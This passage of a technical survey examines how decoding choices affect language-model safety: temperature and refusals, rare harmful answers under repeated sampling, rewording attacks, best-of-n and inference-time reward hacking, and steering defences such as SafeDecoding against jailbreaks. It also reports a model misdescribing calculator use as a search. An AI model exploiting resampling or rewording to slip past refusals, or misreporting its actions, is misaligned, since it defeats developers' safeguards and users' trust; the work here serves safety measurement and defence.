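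However, Yuan and colleagues scored only the prompts that a model had answered safely under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is therefore 100% safe on these prompts, apart from any technical variation, and every other setting can only match it or do worse. This selection excludes prompts that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding but sometimes answers safely under sampling.

Suppose greedy decoding gives safe answers to 70 of 100 prompts. Under sampling, each of those 70 gets a safe answer 90% of the time, and each of the other 30 gets one 25% of the time. The expected number of safe answers is 63 + 7.5, or 70.5, so sampling is slightly safer overall. But sampling would look less safe if we tested only the 70 prompts, where the rate of safe answers falls from 100% to 90%, and safer if we tested only the other 30, where it rises from 0% to 25%.

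The S-Eval result shows that sampling breaks some refusals that greedy decoding would have kept. Whether sampling is less safe overall also depends on how many harmful greedy answers it replaces with safe ones.

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew five answers per prompt from reasoning models and calculated three scores. Safe@1 is the share of the answers that are safe, ConsSafe@5 checks whether at least half are safe, and Safe@5 requires all five to be safe. They report that safety declined with temperature for two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's Safe@5 dropped from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

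Safe@5 would fall when moving from greedy decoding to sampling even if the average answer stayed equally safe. If greedy decoding is always safe on 80% of prompts and never on the rest, Safe@5 is 80%. If sampling is safe 80% of the time on every prompt, Safe@1 is still 80%, but Safe@5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The lower score matters for a service where users can retry a request, but it describes the worst of five answers.

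Jiang and colleagues also published Safe@1 scores for twelve models under greedy decoding and under each developer's usual sampling settings. The table shows the scores of five of these models on StrongReject, a set of requests that violate developers' policies.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 36.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion parameters | 42.8% | 58.0% |
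| DeepSeek-R1, full model | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 76.4% | 72.7% |

Sampling had a higher Safe@1 than greedy decoding in 16 of 24 comparisons across this benchmark and a second one made of adversarial prompts. The comparison is imperfect because greedy decoding was tested on the full sets of 310 and 250 prompts, while sampling was tested on subsets of 60 and 50. Greedy decoding may also have caused loops in some of the smaller models, as it did in mathematics. Still, these results don't suggest that greedy decoding made the average answer safer.

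The calculation about refusals in a response's opening words also applies less directly to reasoning models, because their output begins with reasoning instead of an answer. On StrongReject, Jiang and colleagues found that 22.4% of the responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe final answer. Safety improved most when they supplied an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately.

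### Refusals above T = 1

The clearest losses in safety occur at temperatures higher than most assistants use. Howard and colleagues tested seven post-trained models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts from three benchmarks. They sampled ten answers of up to 128 tokens at each temperature, and three judge models classified each answer by vote as a refusal or not.

The table covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of individual answers that were still coherent refusals on WildJailbreak, the largest benchmark. The second pair gives the percentage of prompts, from all three benchmarks, for which at least one of ten answers was coherent and did not refuse.

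| Model | Still refused, T = 1 | Still refused, T = 2 | At least one non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | At least one non-refusal in ten, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 | 93.0 | 10.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5 | 84.0 | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7 | 93.2 | 10.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.0 | 86.3 | 16.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.3 | 94.9 | 6.8 | 14.5 |
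| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5 | 92.1 | 3.2 | 15.6 |

Across all models and benchmarks, 91.9% of answers at T = 2 were still refusals. The lost refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. If Qwen3.8-27B had failed to refuse 16% of the time on every prompt, about 82% of prompts would have had at least one such answer among ten. The actual figure was 28.4%. Part of the gap exists because incoherent answers count as lost refusals in the first pair of columns but not as non-refusals in the second pair.

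A non-refusal is not necessarily harmful, and some of the prompts were harmless questions that the model should have answered. Howard and colleagues also selected prompts by their greedy result, as Yuan and colleagues did. For Llama, they published a broader measure, the share of all prompts on which the model chose correctly between refusing and answering. On WildJailbreak, this was 83.8% at T = 1, 84.3% at T = 1.5 and 82.4% at T = 2. The share of greedy refusals that remained refusals fell from 98.5% to 92.1% over the same range.

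Llama had refused 795 of the 2,000 prompts in that benchmark, so the lost refusals amount to about 2.5% of all prompts. Correct choices fell by about half as much, 1.3 percentage points, because that measure also counts refusals gained on harmful prompts and unnecessary refusals lost on harmless ones.

Raising the temperature also rarely turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. For the prompts a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, without refusing, 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at T = 2 were harmful.

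These results depend on the truncation method, which kept most of the text readable. In a trial with Llama's default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of answers at T = 1.5 and nearly all at T = 2 were incoherent, so the researchers switched to a truncation method that adapts better to high temperatures. Methods that make high temperatures more practical for creative writing also make the text more likely to be readable when a refusal fails, and so potentially useful to someone with a harmful aim.

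Howard and colleagues propose using greedy decoding only to decide whether to refuse. Their program generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of that model's refusal openings. If they match one, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples an answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.

At T = 2, the program raised the share of greedy refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten answers fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. For requests that the model didn't refuse, the typical response took 2% to 4% longer. Most of the remaining failures involved refusals whose opening was not on the list. The program also preserves unnecessary refusals, and it adds no protection when the most likely opening leads to a harmful answer.

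## Rare harmful answers when a question is asked many times

The refusal tests in the previous section drew at most ten answers per prompt at each temperature, too few to detect a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000. A model can refuse under greedy decoding and in all ten samples, yet still give a harmful answer if enough people ask the same question.

If each sample has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ (see the first section). When p = 0.0001, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. That chance is 1% with 100 samples and 95% with 30,000. The samples may come from one person who keeps asking for a new answer or from thousands of people who each ask once.

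The type of harm determines whether the chance of at least one harmful answer or the average number of harmful answers matters more. Someone who wants instructions for fraud may need only one harmful answer, so the chance of getting one matters more. If the model encourages vulnerable users to hurt themselves, each harmful answer adds to the harm, so the average number matters more.

The formula also shows how much risk a test can miss. If n samples contain no harmful answer, p could still be as high as about 3/n, since a model with that risk would pass the test 5% of the time. This limit is 0.03% after 10,000 clean samples and 26% after ten.

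### Ten thousand answers per question

Angell and colleagues gave five post-trained models 313 harmful queries from StrongReject, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. They took one greedy answer to each query and then drew 10,000 samples at T = 1. The table shows the percentage of queries that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
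| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries that received at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. If every query carried the same risk, a probability of 0.000135 per answer would produce that figure. But the risk varied between queries. In a subset of 100 queries, 11 received a harmful answer within 100 samples, while an equal risk of 0.000135 would predict about one.

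The comparison is also between one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled ones, so it doesn't show that the average sampled answer is more harmful.

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. This can happen when one model's risk is concentrated on a few queries and the other's is spread over many. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer per sample on 5% of queries and no chance on the rest, while model B has a 0.05% chance per sample on half of the queries. With one sample per query, A gives 20 times as many harmful answers as B. After 10,000 samples per query, A has given at least one harmful answer to 5% of the queries and B to nearly 50%.

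### How far the judge's mistakes could inflate the count

A judge that reads 10,000 answers to each question also has 10,000 chances to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 39.5% of questions after 50 harmless answers to each. With 10,000 answers to each question, a rate of 0.01% would be enough to flag 63% of them.

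The judge found harmful answers to 17.9% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. If all of those findings were mistakes, a uniform false-positive rate of about 1 in 50,000 would explain them. If the judge made mistakes equally often on all five models, false positives could account for at most 17.9% of the queries for any model, far less than Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

But judges don't make mistakes equally often on all models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a fine-tuned StrongReject judge had flagged as harmful. Angell and colleagues used the same type of judge. The answers came from four models, mostly under deliberate attack. Four other judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy depended on the model and the attack. Judges should misclassify plain refusals much less often, but the study doesn't measure this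 because its sample contained only flagged answers.

The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers per question instead of stopping at the first. One flagged answer in 10,000 is weak evidence that a model is unsafe on that question and several hundred are strong evidence, but the table above counts both cases the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several judges on repeated samples by asking Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful questions 100 times each at T = 0.8. A check for missing refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 questions, partly because it accepted incoherent text. A trained classifier counted successes on 80% of them, and a Qwen3 model following StrongReject's criteria did so on 50%. One researcher estimated about 42% from an informal reading. With a single answer per question, all three automated methods counted no successes. The choice of judge therefore greatly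 changes the measured increase but doesn't explain all of it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that repeated sampling produced many more harmful answers even after correcting for false positives.

### Estimating a small risk with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second, less safe model and correcting for the difference. Let h(x) be 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated risk of the original model is

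(1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are samples from the second model, P(x) is the answer's sequence probability under the original model, and Q(x) is its sequence probability under the second.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the second model gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer will probably never appear, so the estimated risk will be zero. In 500 samples from the second model, it will appear about 100 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability.

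Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. They also used the method to estimate how often two models invented facts or agreed excessively with the user. The method saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed system. It can also miss a kind of harm that the second model rarely produces, and then the estimate will usually be too low. Very small estimates are hard to check by direct sampling. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples leave a range of about 0.0005 to 0.0018 for the true risk, and some published estimates are below 10⁻¹¹.

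### What low temperature and truncation do to the tail

Lowering the temperature reduces a rare risk much more than a common one. Suppose a harmful answer has a total probability of 0.0001 at T = 1, either because it depends on a single token with probability 0.0001 or because it requires four unlikely tokens in a row, each with probability 0.1. At each of these steps, the only alternative is a token that leads to a refusal. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

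| Decoding | One token at 0.0001 | Four tokens at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 63% | 63% |
| T = 0.7 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 63% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the single very unlikely token but doesn't affect the four-token route. At each step of that route, the refusing token has a probability of 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the program keeps the other token too. Because truncation applies to each step separately, it can leave in a very unlikely answer made up entirely of moderately unlikely tokens.

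Typical sampling settings therefore don't rule out rare harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues used top-k 40, top-p 0.9 and T = 0.8, and by the informal reading they still obtained harmful answers to about 42% of the questions. Angell and colleagues' results at T = 1 may overstate the risk of a system that runs at a lower temperature, but they didn't test intermediate temperatures, which would show by how much.

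Truncation also protects less at high temperatures if the program applies temperature before truncating, as three widely used programs for running models do. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that in this order, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by top-p from 2 to about 90,000. If the program truncates first, the number of tokens kept doesn't change with temperature.

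All of this assumes that the safe option is more probable at each step, which was not the case for the borderline request in the previous section. A low temperature therefore makes harmful answers rarer for most queries but more frequent for a few.

### Different wordings of the same question

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so a model that refuses a question will refuse it again if the wording is the same. Rephrasing the question may still produce a harmful answer. If the model's greedy answer is harmful for one wording in 1,000, and 1,000 users each choose a wording at random, the chance that at least one of them receives a harmful answer is again 63%.

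Rewording a query without changing its meaning can change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues often saw changes this large when they had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, even though the rewrites were not designed to defeat safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's risk rose from 0.0002 to 0.45, high enough that greedy decoding could easily produce a harmful answer.

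The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the researchers checked it with fresh samples. With 100 samples per query, the riskiest rewrite raised the share of queries with a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the risk that remains at temperature 0. They gave very small models random inputs, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely output. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Importance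 sampling, applied to inputs instead of answers, generally worked best.

Larger models also have rare failures under greedy decoding. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for extremely long or repetitive output from ten open-weight models, and for long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found such failures in every model. Greedy decoding encourages loops, so some of these failures might be rarer under sampling. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, so the estimated probabilities can help compare models but not predict how often real users would see the problem.

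### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may be able to test 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will receive millions. Jones and colleagues tried to predict the highest risk among many queries from the highest risks among a few. They convert each query's risk p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the riskiest queries

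ln(share of queries with a score above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest expected score by the same amount and so multiplies −ln p by a constant factor.

For example, suppose the highest risk is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest risk will be about 0.002 among 10,000 queries and 0.017 among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably find no harmful answers.

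Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

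In most of these tests, "risk" meant the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted sampled answers that contained a key term. The forecasts in that experiment were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest risk would exceed 0.5.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that n new queries include one with a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Estimates from 30% of their rewritten queries predicted this chance well for the other 70%. But the formula can't account for queries riskier than any in the test without an extrapolation like the one Jones and colleagues use.

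Both approaches assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful answers will adapt their questions to the model. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI takes its test queries from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that removes identifying details and the last reply from recent ChatGPT conversations, then has the new model write a replacement reply. Another model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model writes one reply per conversation, so the results reflect both differences in users' wording and the randomness of sampling.

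The researchers compared forecasts for three GPT-5-series models with the rates measured after release. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

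OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

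Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that depend on a new tool or feature, because the old conversations give the model no opportunity to use it.

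## Choosing or steering with an outside judge

Drawing several answers to a harmful request makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, but also that at least one is safe. The user sees whichever answer the program selects. The scores considered so far came from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its samples. A program can instead use a separate judge, such as a reward model, a safety classifier, a code scanner or a test suite. An outside judge can pick an improbable answer, so this approach works even when the safe answer isn't the most likely one, provided the judge is accurate and the model produces a safe answer at least occasionally.

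### How far selection moves the output

To measure how far best-of-n moves the output, imagine every answer the model could give, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and let u be an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1, measured by probability. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n samples has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is

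log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It grows slowly, to 4.5 nats at n = 256 and 10 at n = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model almost never gives the same answer twice. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5. Selection can at most double the probability of the preferred answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The same limit would apply to a stock refusal that already makes up half of a model's samples.

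Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any particular answer by at most n. If the only safe answer has a probability of 0.1%, sixteen samples raise it to at most 1.6%, even with a perfect judge. The same limit applies to mistakes. If the judge scores a rare harmful answer highest, the user gets that answer whenever it is among the samples, so the risk grows with n, as in the previous section.

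### A filter worked by hand

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. A program samples eight answers independently, and a judge rejects the unsafe ones. If the judge is perfect, the program fails to find a safe answer only when all eight are unsafe, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%.

Now suppose the judge misses 20% of unsafe answers and rejects 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 samples, 8 unsafe answers and 54 safe ones pass, so 12.9% of the answers that pass are unsafe. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but doesn't change this percentage. A second judge with the same error rates would cut it to 3.2% if the two judges' mistakes were independent, but would change nothing if they made the same mistakes.

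The result also depends on how often the model is unsafe to begin with.

| Unsafe samples | All eight unsafe | Unsafe share of what the imperfect judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost never | 0.2% |
| 40% | 0.07% | 12.9% |
| 90% | 43% | 66.7% |
| 100% | always | 100% |

An average unsafe rate of 40% over many prompts can therefore be misleading. If the model is always unsafe on 40% of the prompts and never on the rest, even a perfect judge has nothing safe to choose for those 40%, as in the Copilot task where all 24 options had the same flaw. The judge can still help by withholding the answer.

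### Test suites and scanners as judges

A test suite is a more reliable judge of code than most, but it measures whether code works rather than whether it is secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 91 programming prompts covering 34 types of vulnerability. It uses unit tests to check whether each program works and two scanners, CodeQL and Sonar, to check whether it is secure.

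Two of their measures show how much selecting programs by tests would help. With Llama3-8B and top-p sampling, a single program was both working and secure 46.5% of the time. Drawing ten programs and picking one at random from those that pass the tests would raise this to 57.9%. For the six models without special security training, the equivalent gain was 9 to 15 percentage points. All of the gain comes from discarding broken programs, since the tests don't detect vulnerabilities in programs that work.

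A scanner could make that distinction, but it would also accept an empty function, so a sensible selection process would require both. It would then need a different scanner to measure the result, because if one scanner both selects and grades the code, every selected program passes, even if it has flaws the scanner can't detect.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward models make subtler mistakes than a yes-or-no filter, and best-of-n selects for answers they overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this makes the selected answers worse. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those models to select answers, and scored the selected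 answers with the gold model.

As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it closely followed

R = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence given above, and α and β depend on the small reward model. R is the improvement over a single sample. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

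The coefficients in the following table are invented. Both reward models have α = 1, but the better one has β = 0.25 and the worse one has β = 0.5.

| n | d | Better reward model | Worse reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With the worse model, 150 samples are no better than one, and 1,000 are worse than one. With the better model, 16 samples achieve 90% of the possible gain. A developer who doesn't know the coefficients therefore loses little by drawing few samples.

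Larger reward models and more training data gave better results in the experiment, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of data. Their gold score represents general human preference, so the curve doesn't directly measure harm.

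### Limiting the judge's influence

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

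One of their remedies, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With three answers scoring 3, 2 and 1, λ = 1 gives them chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is the one at which the covariance between true quality and the judge's score reaches zero. As in the covariance rule from the second section, raising λ helps only while better answers still tend to score higher.

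Finding that point requires some measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once from a judge too expensive for everyday use. In an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the reward model wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. From about n = 50 upward, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A reward model that is right about 95% of responses can therefore still lead to poor choices when a program always picks the highest-scored response.

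Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can do as well as any method under favourable conditions if n is well chosen, but gets worse once n is too large. Their alternative weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to answers below the threshold. The weight grows linearly rather than exponentially with the score, which limits the influence of a single inflated score.

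They tested both methods on questions with known answers, using Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary output. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, alternative | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
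| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The alternative clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n had made answers worse. Most other differences between the two methods were within the margin of error, even though the researchers tuned the alternative's main setting and fixed n at a very high value. The choice of reward model mattered much more. With the same selection rule, replacing OASST with Llama-RM turned a loss of 5.6% into a gain of 12.1%.

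The best method also depends on what a researcher measures. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats another in a direct comparison. By that measure, earlier alternatives to best-of-n are provably suboptimal. Ordinary best-of-n can still exploit a reward model's errors, but Sriraman and Block propose a variant that provably cannot.

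### A safety filter followed by a ranking

Many systems combine the two kinds of judge. A safety classifier first removes the answers it labels unsafe, and a reward model then picks the one it scores highest from the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the second step can undo the first.

In their artificial example, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass by mistake, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe ones, so it rates the safe answers higher on average but makes its largest errors on the unsafe ones. A safe answer scores above 1.6 about once in 32,000 times, while an unsafe answer that has passed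 the filter does so 8% of the time. The share of returned answers that are unsafe therefore rises from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the answers that pass would keep that share near 2.5%.

Real models showed a milder version of this effect. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with the classifier Llama Guard 3, and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. They used a third model, the HarmBench classifier, to identify which of the returned answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When they ranked the same filtered answers with a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

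The researchers also separated cases where every answer that passed was unsafe from those where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one. At 256 samples, the first kind made up 1.6% of the returned answers with either reward model, while the second made up 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A safe answer was nearly always available, so most of the remaining harm came from how the reward models ranked the answers.

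Wachi and colleagues applied the cautious weighting of Huang, Block and colleagues to answers that pass a filter. With the Beaver reward model, this kept the unsafe rate closer to that of random choice. With Skywork, the unsafe rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. When the reward model already favours safe answers, limiting its influence removes some of the benefit. Developers therefore need to test the filter and the ranking together, with the number of samples they intend to use.

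### Steering each token with a second model

Selection has to wait for finished answers. A program can also change the token probabilities while the model is writing. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this for toxicity with two additional models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If P⁺ and P⁻ are their probabilities for the next token, the new probability is

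P_new(v) ∝ P(v) × (P⁺(v)/P⁻(v))^α

One of their examples is a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the base model gives "her", the violent continuation, a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.4, the expert gives each 0.5, and the anti-expert gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 2, the method multiplies the base model's probability for "her" by 0.39 and for "his" by 6.25. After normalization, the probability of "his" rises from 0.4 to 0.91.

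Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sampling 25 continuations of each at top-p 0.9. The share of prompts that led GPT-2 Large to produce at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone gave 46.4%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the toxic model. An expert and anti-expert built on GPT-2 also lowered the share for a small GPT-3 model, from 51.5% to 11.1%.

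The steered text was less probable. Its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 25.5 to 32.4 as measured with a larger GPT-2 model. Human raters still found it about as fluent as the original.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, applied a similar idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They noticed that under attack "Sure" often becomes the most likely first token, while words that begin refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", remain among the likely alternatives. Greedy decoding then picks "Sure", and the model complies.

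Their method trains an expert on refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of an answer, the program considers only tokens that rank highly in both models, and computes

P_new(v) = P(v) + α × (P_expert(v) − P(v))

before rescaling. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "I" 0.05, and the expert gives them 0.70 and 0.25. With α = 3, the setting Xu and colleagues used, "Sure" falls to 0.30 and "I" rises to 0.65. The expert doesn't have to prefer the refusal itself. It only has to find it more likely than the original model does. For an innocent question the two models mostly agree, so the formula changes little.

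Without a defence, six kinds of attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B in 40% to 100% of attempts. With SafeDecoding, they succeeded in 0% to 9%. These figures overstate safety because they count any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe, and in 31 of 250 responses the model refused and then helped anyway. However, GPT-4's ratings of harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell, from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4. SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, which leaves the rest of the answer unprotected, the same weakness that Qi and colleagues found in safety training.

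After steering, Xu and colleagues decoded greedily. Top-p sampling made attacks slightly more successful because it sometimes drew a harmful token that the formula had made less likely. Favouring probable text makes the output safer once a second model has made the refusal probable.

Like selection, neither method can produce a safe continuation to which the original model gives very low probability. DExperts reweights only the tokens left after the base model's own truncation, and SafeDecoding requires the refusal to rank highly in both models.

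### Rules for secure code

A programmer can often state what secure code must contain, and constrained decoding enforces such rules as the model generates the code. Fu, Baker and colleagues required some phrases, such as a check that an array index is within bounds, and forbade others, such as the name of an unsafe function.

Their program keeps several partial texts, as beam search does, but extends them partly by sampling. It blocks tokens that would complete a forbidden phrase and forces some of the partial texts to begin a required one. It then groups the texts by how far they have met the requirements and keeps the most probable in each group. Without this grouping, ordinary continuations would displace the forced ones, which are usually less probable.

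The table compares this method with top-p sampling and with the same kind of beam sampling without rules. The last column is the third divided by the second. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, top-p | 49.9 | 26.1 | 52 |
| CodeGen-2.7B, beam sampling | 61.4 | 33.8 | 55 |
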